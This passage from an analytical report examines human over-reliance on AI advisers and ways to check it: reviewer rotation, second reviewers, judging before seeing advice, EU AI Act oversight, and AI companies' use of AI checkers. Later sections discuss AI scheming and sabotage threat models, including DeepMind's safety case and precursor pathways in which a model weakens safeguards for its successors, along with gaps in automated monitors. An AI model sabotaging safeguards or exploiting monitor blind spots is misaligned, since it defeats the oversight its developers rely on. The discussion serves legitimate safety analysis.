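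The override rate would now look perfect, but accuracy would fall from 95.0% to 92.2%. At $10,000 per wrong decision, the quota would cost about $275,000 a week. The problem would show up in override accuracy, which would drop from 50% to 22%. This is a good reason to track override rate and override accuracy together.

Reviewers might also meet the quota by overturning refusals rather than picking cases at random. This would be the easiest way, since wrongful payments seldom lead to complaints.

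Other indicators have similar weaknesses. Reviewers can meet a minimum review time by leaving files open, and managers can raise the figure for unaided accuracy by testing only their best staff. Prégent and Grinbaum discuss a related "tick-box" problem, in which people believe that completing a checklist guarantees they have met the requirement behind it. They encourage group discussion while people use the checklist. An office could similarly treat a bad figure as a reason to investigate, keep it out of individual pay reviews, and have someone outside the team collect the data.

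### The outage of 3 September 2026

An outage tests an institution at a time its managers did not choose. On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

Anthropic's incident lasted just under three hours, from 13:26 to 16:23 UTC, according to *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen writes that people using a coding agent that morning could not simply switch because the obvious alternatives were down too. That claim is slightly overstated. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first incident lasted about 34 minutes and affected only some users, although a second period of errors followed.

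The outage shows why having several suppliers may give less protection than it seems. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the affected "compute partners". Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three failures had a common cause. Still, a customer with two AI contracts would need to know whether both suppliers rent computers from the same place.

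The reports did not measure how institutions coped, and a three-hour outage might barely show up in an institution's figures. The invented office normally decides 75 claims in three hours. Without the adviser, its ten reviewers would decide about 15, so 60 would be late. Each reviewer could catch up with less than two and a half hours of overtime, and the weekly total would still be 1,000. The office would learn more by recording whether reviewers decided claims alone, waited, or opened another AI system on their phones during the outage.

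Longer interruptions would be better evidence. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is an early example. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises a study of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work, and that less experienced users improved. But it covered a short period only months after ChatGPT's release, so few people had had time to lose skills or reorganise their work. It is now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring the effects of a similar interruption.

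### Measuring dependence more widely

Comparing institutions would require a common measure. Šucha proposes a *dependency index*, which tracks the gap between how well an institution's people perform with AI and without it. A regulator could ask every benefits office to report its index each year.

The result would depend heavily on how "performance" was measured. The invented office's gap in accuracy grows only from 17 to 21 percentage points over the two years, but its gap in correct decisions per week grows from 170 to 802, because by month 24 the ten reviewers working alone would get only 148 claims right (200 claims at 74% accuracy). An index of individual accuracy would miss most of the office's dependence, which comes from having too few people.

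The gap also widens when AI improves, even if nobody loses any skill. If a new adviser raised the invented office's final accuracy from 95% to 99%, the index would rise by four points. Offices should therefore report unaided performance separately.

Measuring how well the AI performs alone would also help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for companies that use AI to develop AI, suggests comparing teams of people and AI with people alone and AI alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An institution with a large dependency index may therefore also have reviewers who don't improve on the AI's work.

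Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence over whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that is created by people. Their political indicators include AI's role in forming policy and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

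Some of these proposals would be hard to carry out. If a person approves every decision, official statistics might record no decisions made by AI, even in an office where reviewers approve everything unread. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical. GDP growth could hide that loss, just as good output figures hide the invented office's dependence.

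Incident reports provide data, but mainly about over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues classified 1,339 incidents by giving three language models only the title and description of each one. They counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three models agreed, which gave 147 cases, or 11%.

One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. Ibrahim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims. Half of the 100 incidents were supposed to be ones the models had labelled over-reliance, but the published results imply that only 37 were.

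If those 37 and the other 63 were random samples of their groups, the published total of 147 could be far too low. The researcher confirmed 26 of the 37, which suggests that about 103 of the 147 were genuine. But the researcher found over-reliance in 11 of the other 63, which suggests the models missed around 208 more cases. The true total would then be about 310, more than twice the published count.

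Even a perfect classification would cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A rise in reports could mean that over-reliance is spreading, that more people use AI, or that journalists have become more interested in it. If the invented office wrongly paid 25 people a week and none of them complained, the database would probably never include these errors.

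## Rotating reviewers, second reviewers and judging before seeing the advice

An office whose reviewers have stopped checking properly can bring in new people, assign two people to each claim, or have reviewers decide before they see the advice. Auditors, pilots and doctors used versions of these measures long before AI advisers existed, with mixed results. All three measures work best when people form their views separately, which is harder when everyone sees the same AI recommendation.

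### What rotation can fix

Rotation moves reviewers to other work after a set period and gives their cases to someone else. The new reviewer has not seen months of good recommendations, has no personal attachment to the adviser or its supplier, and looks at old approvals afresh. In the hypothetical benefits office, someone who takes over a renewal might notice that a predecessor approved it three years in a row because of a misread tenancy agreement.

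This resembles the memory reset in Oberman's model, except that it replaces the people who have the habit instead of wiping the adviser's memory. It fails if the newcomers have the same habit. If the invented office's ten reviewers swapped claims, each claim would go to someone who had seen just as many good recommendations from the same system. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* raises a similar doubt about auditors in China, where the incoming auditor often has close connections to the outgoing one.

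Even real newcomers may not check carefully. Jones and colleagues found that people rely heavily on AI from the first conversation. Rotation can undo only the part of over-reliance that builds up with use. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This would interrupt the habit more thoroughly than rotation, because a reviewer working unaided has no advice to accept, but it would slow the work. If one of the ten reviewers were always working unaided, the invented office would decide 920 claims a week instead of 1,000.

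### Evidence from auditors and loan officers

The best available evidence on rotating reviewers is indirect and comes from auditing, where rotation has a much longer history than in AI review. Many countries require auditors to rotate because a long relationship with a client may make them unwilling to challenge its accounts.

Some evidence for rotation comes from China, where the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* describes a study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang of 6,341 annual audits between 2006 and 2010. Audit firms had to report each company's earnings before the audit as well as after it, so the researchers could see when an auditor had made a company correct its figures. Corrections were more likely in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the replacement's first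 year.

The corrections in the replacement's first year suggest that a new reviewer catches errors the previous one missed. The corrections in the departing partner's last year suggest that people also work more carefully when they know a successor will review their work. An office could get some of this second benefit without rotating anyone by having colleagues re-examine a sample of old approvals.

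Italy has required auditor rotation since 1975, with unfavourable results. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year while charging 16% less. Their later fees more than made up for the discount, and outgoing auditors charged 7% extra in their final year. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than later. In Italy the whole audit firm changes, while in China only the partner does, so Italian rotation probably loses more knowledge of the client.

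American evidence is closer to the Italian evidence. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, which is the problem rotation is meant to fix, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped. Another American study found no improvement in the first year or two after rotation, a co-author told CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

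Factory inspections look more like claims review, because an inspector visits many sites and looks for specific faults. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Toffel, 2015) covers nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, which supports rotation. But less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so replacing a veteran with a novice could cancel the benefit.

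Rotation also seems to work better when a successor can check what a predecessor did. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that regularly gave borrowers a new loan officer. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower wrote more accurate reports, which included more bad news about whether the borrower would repay. *Costs of Job Rotation* describes the opposite effect when an officer's knowledge is "soft", meaning nobody else can verify it. The bank then can't tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one for a bad loan, and both have less reason to work hard. If the invented office rotated reviewers, it should therefore make them record which documents they checked.

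People can also get around rotation rules. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) examined partners who rotated off a client voluntarily and later came back. The partners who filled in for them did not produce better audits.

The direct cost of rotation might be modest. If a newcomer in the invented office needed 17% more time per claim for a year, as in Italy, they would check about 85 claims a week instead of 100. Replacing two of the ten reviewers each year would leave the office about 29 claims short each week, or roughly $600 of staff time. A bigger risk is that the office would rotate out the former caseworkers, the only people there who have decided claims alone. It could limit this loss by moving one person at a time and having each successor shadow the person leaving first, as Gipper and colleagues found American audit firms do.

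### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose that two reviewers each miss half of the adviser's mistakes. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same mistake 25% of the time. In general, the share that both miss is

*m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)*

where *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 37.5%.

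Reviewers may tend to miss the same errors because some claims are hard for everyone. If they share an adviser, its bad advice also reaches both of them on the same claim. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

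If two of these radiologists read the same mammogram with the same wrong suggestion, and nothing else linked their errors, two inexperienced readers would both get it wrong 64% of the time and two very experienced readers 30% of the time. A second reader who had not seen the suggestion would probably help much more than one who had.

Experiments with automated systems suggest that pairs often do no better than individuals. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes 48 students working alone and 48 pairs who flew simulated flights with an automated aid. The aid gave wrong instructions six times. Participants knew that the instruments on their screens were always accurate, but on average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference. The second person was also doing multiplication problems, so the study did not test someone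 whose only job was to check.

One explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant and verify an automated system's decisions. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 decisions, while those who believed a partner was also checking fully checked 85. Together, the partners covered 125 decisions, not significantly more than one person working alone did.

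*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found the same pattern when there were real failures to catch. People who shared the monitoring individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

The table applies these findings to the invented office, where the adviser makes 50 mistakes a week.

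| Invented office | Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Mistakes that get through | Left per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | n/a | 50% | 25 |
| Two reviewers, independent | 50% | 0 | 25% | 12 or 13 |
| Two reviewers, correlated | 50% | 0.5 | 37.5% | 19 |
| Two reviewers, correlated, each catching 25% fewer | 62.5% | 0.5 | 51% | 25 |

Even if the two reviewers tended to miss the same mistakes, the second review would be worth its cost. It would take $20,000 a week in staff time and prevent about six more mistakes, saving over $60,000. If the reviewers also checked less carefully because a colleague was checking too, the office would spend the $20,000 and gain nothing.

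Adding still more people could make the checking less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which sharing the work makes each person about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

The invented office could reduce loafing by recording each reviewer's catches separately and telling the reviewers it does. It should also hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. To make their misses more independent, it could also hide the adviser's recommendation, but then the second reviewer would need two hours per claim instead of 24 minutes. Doing this for every claim would take 50 people, as many as the office employed before it bought the adviser.

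### Judging first, delayed advice and forced reflection

People tend to give extra weight to whatever they see first, and this may be a particular problem with AI advice. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and other users' reviews before rating a product. The AI summary influenced their ratings more when it came first, while the users' reviews had the same influence in either position. Product ratings have no right answer, so the experiment can't show which order led to better judgements. But it suggests that a reviewer should read the claimant's documents before the adviser's recommendation.

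A stricter approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such "cognitive forcing functions" to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, which much later research builds on.

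The analysis covered 199 online participants, who looked at photos of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

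| Participants' choices | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that this approach also made people rely less on correct advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time if they were forced to think, compared with 72% if they saw the advice immediately.

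This trade-off could be worse with a better adviser. Suppose forcing had effects of the same size in the invented office, where only 5% of the advice is wrong. A 19-point gain on the claims with wrong advice would add about one percentage point to overall accuracy, and a five-point loss on the other 95% would subtract almost five. The effects would probably differ for trained reviewers, but an office should measure how forcing changes accuracy when the advice is right as well as when it is wrong.

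Deciding first did no better than the other two forcing designs, so a delay is attractive. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 1,000 claims would take the invented office only about eight hours a week. But 30 seconds, though long enough to form an opinion about a plate of food, is far too short to read a case file. The office could instead withhold the recommendation until the reviewer had opened the main documents and written down a key fact, such as the claimant's income.

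*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs worked especially badly for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging before seeing the advice had mixed effects in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of predictions about defendants.

Staff acceptance is another obstacle. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found the forcing designs more complex, though they did not trust or like them significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating, and that too much interruption can overload them and worsen their work.

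For these reasons, judging first probably suits a small share of difficult or costly claims. If the invented office used it for 50 claims a week, at two hours each, its reviewers would have about 19 minutes for each of the other 950 claims instead of 24. The office would need an extra reviewer or two, or good evidence that people could improve on the adviser for those 50 claims in particular.

### Workloads and rewards

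None of these measures can work if reviewers lack the time to check. The invented office's caseload fills the whole week, so a reviewer who spends four hours in meetings has to skip ten checks or rush the rest. Limiting each reviewer to 80 claims would require three more people, who would cost $6,000 a week. The limit would pay for itself if it prevented one $10,000 mistake every week and a half.

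Making checks easier would also save time. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, totalling 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An AI adviser that linked each figure to the page it came from might therefore help more than one that wrote a longer justification.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, sharing long or high-stakes oversight between several people, and dropping targets that reward volume. Breaks matter because vigilance can fall during a session, as the drop in catches by Claude Code testers suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also say that an overseer should not benefit when the AI's output gets approved. In the invented office, a reviewer whose bonus depended on clearing claims would have this conflict of interest.

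Rewarding correct overrides could correct the balance, but a careless scheme would encourage guessing. If the office paid for every correct override and charged nothing for wrong ones, reviewers could earn money by overriding at random. Suppose that a reviewer gains *R* for a right override and loses *P* for a wrong one, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the advice is wrong. Overriding then pays when

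*q > P ÷ (R + P)*

If the reward and the penalty are equal, the threshold is one half, and overrides improve accuracy only above that point. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the office could set the penalty for wrongly overturning a refusal at one-third of the reward. Reviewers would then gain by overturning any refusal they thought was more than 25% likely to be wrong.

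Somebody would still have to work out which overrides were right. Checking 20 a week, at two hours each, would take one person's whole working week. Planted mistakes would take less time to score because the office already knows the answers.

A sense of responsibility might make people check more carefully without payments, but managers may not be able to create it by telling people they are accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. That may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check carefully. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites more encouraging flight-simulation research,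 in which making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

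The Act also requires a second reviewer, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in camera footage to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

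The word "separately" strengthens the two-person rule by preventing one officer from just countersigning the other's decision. But both officers start from the same suggested match, so their errors may be correlated. If each wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, 4% would get past both officers if their errors were independent, but 12% would at a correlation of 0.5.

Critics often say that such rules require awareness of automation bias more than proof that oversight works. Mitchell and colleagues say that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that training about the bias, prompts to verify and exposure to failures have done little to reduce it.

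Skitka's results on training are slightly more encouraging. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Just telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching people about the bias may reduce the problem without solving it, and an on-screen warning, probably the easiest way to show compliance, may do nothing.

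In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) criticises the Act for treating oversight mainly as a relationship between an AI system and its overseer. Banks argues that professionals develop the expertise oversight requires by working with others, and that an adviser that seems certain may make them less likely to consult colleagues. The invented office could respond by having reviewers discuss difficult claims with each other. Each reviewer should record their own view first, because otherwise the discussion would make their errors more alike.

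Requiring proof would be harder than requiring awareness, because a regulator would have to decide how many mistakes reviewers may miss, and a small office might not handle enough cases to show that it met the standard. But the Act says people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence, such as the results of reliance drills. An office whose reviewers caught almost none of 30 planted mistakes would find it hard to argue that its training and warnings were enough.

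## AI companies' reliance on their own models, and AI checks on AI work

Dependence on AI matters more for human control inside AI companies than almost anywhere else. These companies use their models to write code, do safety research and monitor other models, so a mistake that staff miss can end up in the training data, tests and safeguards of later models. By contrast, when a benefits office relies too much on its AI adviser, most of the harm falls on its own claimants. AI companies also increasingly use AI to check AI's work, which catches many mistakes that people miss but makes people depend on the checker.

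### How mistakes reach later models

Suppose the AI adviser at the invented benefits office misreads a new tenancy form, and reviewers approve the resulting decisions. The supplier then uses the approved claims to train and test the next adviser. The new adviser learns the mistake and passes the test because the answer key contains the same mistake. An AI company takes a similar risk when its model helps to write both the training data and the tests for the next one.

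AI companies already use their own models heavily. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that its staff were using to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Models can also do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

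METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the causes of the speed-up add together, removing AI would cut the pace by 40%, from 2 to 1.2 times the previous pace. The drop would be larger if staff had also got out of practice at working without it. But the estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

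Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a model helping with AI research would have opportunities to sabotage the safeguards on its successors. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the institute tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, and report no confirmed cases of sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. This is some reassurance about deliberate sabotage by those models, but an unintentional error could reach later models in the same way.

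### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to fall short on both.

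Six outside reviewers then spent about one day a week for three months on the case. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. They published their findings in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens the company's safety infrastructure and a more capable successor later exploits the weaknesses. They rated the plausibility of a misaligned model doing this deliberately as low to moderate, but rising.

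Over-reliance could have the same effect without bad intent. Teams start by using AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and unit tests. It does these well, so they give it more freedom and check it less. Eventually it writes most new software or runs large parts of the research, and people no longer understand the work well enough to notice problems. Barrett and colleagues call this a "functional loss of control" and say it can happen even if the model is fully aligned. They consider it highly plausible wherever oversight is not robust.

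They base this judgement on how organisations in other industries have drifted into failure. They had little information about which DeepMind teams used Gemini or how anyone oversaw that use. The review is therefore good evidence that the safety case left out a route to severe harm, but weak evidence that DeepMind is on that route.

The reviewers also dispute the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, though nobody was hiding anything. An AI model with similar access could presumably do as much damage by mistake.

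DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. As the reviewers understand it, the company deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned. DeepMind had also listed objections to its own argument, but said the case should hold for the near future, including for immediate successors released within four months.

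DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers judged the case as support for a deployment decision when they could not tell whether the company had used it for that or published it as research. But the assumption about human oversight is a real weakness, because over-reliance erodes that oversight.

### The case for automated approval

The best evidence for replacing human approval with AI checks comes from Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a separate Claude model decides whether the coding agent may take a potentially risky action. The checking model receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get an action approved. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

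In Anthropic's tester study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused only 13.6%. The full results follow from the published totals:

| Dangerous commands | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the testers with the check would cut the number of dangerous commands that get through from 910 to 116. Keeping both would cut it to 110, only six fewer. The check also performed just as well late in long sessions, when the testers did worst.

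The check also causes few interruptions. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. People who no longer have to approve routine actions could spend that time reviewing the few actions that matter.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, looking for harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained such an action, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

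This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or done less risky work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

A bigger problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode. Auto-mode sessions could be flagged that much more often if they contain more actions, and so have more chances to trigger a flag. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the rate of serious harm per session, or per thousand actions, in each mode.

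Anthropic sells the product, ran the comparison and commissioned the tester study, which could bias the results. Outside firms also attacked the check in tests, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The gap in the tester study is so wide that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, but the study compares the check with people who were barely checking. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every command carefully.

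Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Anthropic also uses auto mode as the default for Claude Code internally, but still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

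An engineer at the software company Gusto says in an interview that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Anthropic published the interview to promote auto mode, so it may not represent customers in general. But using auto mode for routine work and checking dangerous work by hand seems sensible, provided that people can tell in advance which work is dangerous.

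### Depending on the checker

A company that replaces human approval with an automated check needs a way to notice when the check fails. Otherwise, staff may struggle to tell a broken check from a week without problems, since neither produces alarms. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, had a gap that went unnoticed by the company for eleven months. The gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

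An AI search can also miss things because it never looks at them. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The agent found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

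Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious. A person working full time would need more than 70 years to read those 9.2 million at one minute each. People could not do this job without AI, but the outside request led them to a gap that the AI search had left.

Testing a checker also requires people who can recognise its mistakes. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. If employees stop reviewing actions, this source of test cases will shrink.

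They may also lose the skill to judge the cases that remain, as the organisation in Gan and Gan's model does when its automated checker improves. Clicking through routine prompts was probably never good practice for this, given how badly the testers did. Writing and debugging code is better practice, but coding agents are taking over that work too. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that if models wrote millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could become very hard to tell whether the models were doing what people intended.

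### Whether models make the same mistakes

A second AI system is most useful as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the invented office buys another adviser that is also 95% accurate. Both advisers decide all 1,000 claims, and reviewers look only at the claims on which the advisers disagree. The table uses the same formula for correlated errors as the earlier example with two human reviewers.

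| Correlation between the advisers' errors | Mistakes both make per week | Claims sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 47 or 48 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 9 or 10 |

If the errors were independent, the invented office's ten reviewers would have about four hours for each disputed claim and would miss only two or three mistakes a week. At a correlation of 0.5, they would miss ten times as many. There would also be half as many disagreements, which managers could easily take as a sign that the advisers had become more reliable.

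Some evidence suggests that AI systems share blind spots. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, every system missed the same seven planted errors. The tester study also suggests that people and AI find some of the same cases hard. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Models also seem to have similar preferences. *TIGER* (2026) collected ratings of research ideas from three AI models and two human researchers. It trained a separate predictor on each rater's judgements and tested how well each predictor could tell which of two ideas another rater would prefer. The table averages the published results.

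| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | Another AI model | 84% |
| One AI model | A human | 57% |
| One human | The other human | 75% |

Guessing would score 50%, so knowing one AI model's preferences helps a lot in predicting another model's, but little in predicting a human's. The closest match, about 91%, was between Google's Gemini 3.7 and Anthropic's Haiku, so a checker from a different company may not be very independent. But the human sample was only two people, and all the predictors started from the same AI model.

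Trehan and Chopra (2026) found something similar in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, which asked models to choose the next step for a research project. When models departed from the human authors' choices, they sometimes agreed on the same alternatives. Neither study measured errors directly, since there is no answer key for the best research idea. Shared taste would still matter if one model proposed research and another decided whether to fund it.

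Shared errors could also have affected Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, because an AI model graded the harm in them. The automated check had already blocked the dangerous actions it detected. If the grader tended to miss similar kinds of actions, it would be especially likely to miss the dangerous ones that were not blocked, and auto mode would look safer than it was. Having people grade a random sample of sessions, without knowing which mode each one used, would help to show whether this happened.

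### How well models judge research

Models do well at safety research when they can measure success, as with the agents that reduced ten alignment failures. Deciding which research is worth doing is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing. Most models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

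Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A model can apparently be good at carrying out tasks without sharing experts' judgement about research, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

The test covers the clearest cases and leaves out many on which experts disagree. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them discuss their disagreements and then keeping only pairs with confident ratings and a wide gap in scores. Another limit is that the test measures whether a model agrees with experts, who could be wrong about which research would succeed.

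Other evidence also suggests that models have trouble choosing promising research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers published later. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals furthest behind on expected chance of success. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation, so a busy manager might find a weak proposal convincing.

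For now, AI companies need people who can judge research. If those people let models choose the projects, they will get less practice at choosing, and their companies will have fewer independent judgements for testing whether the models have improved.

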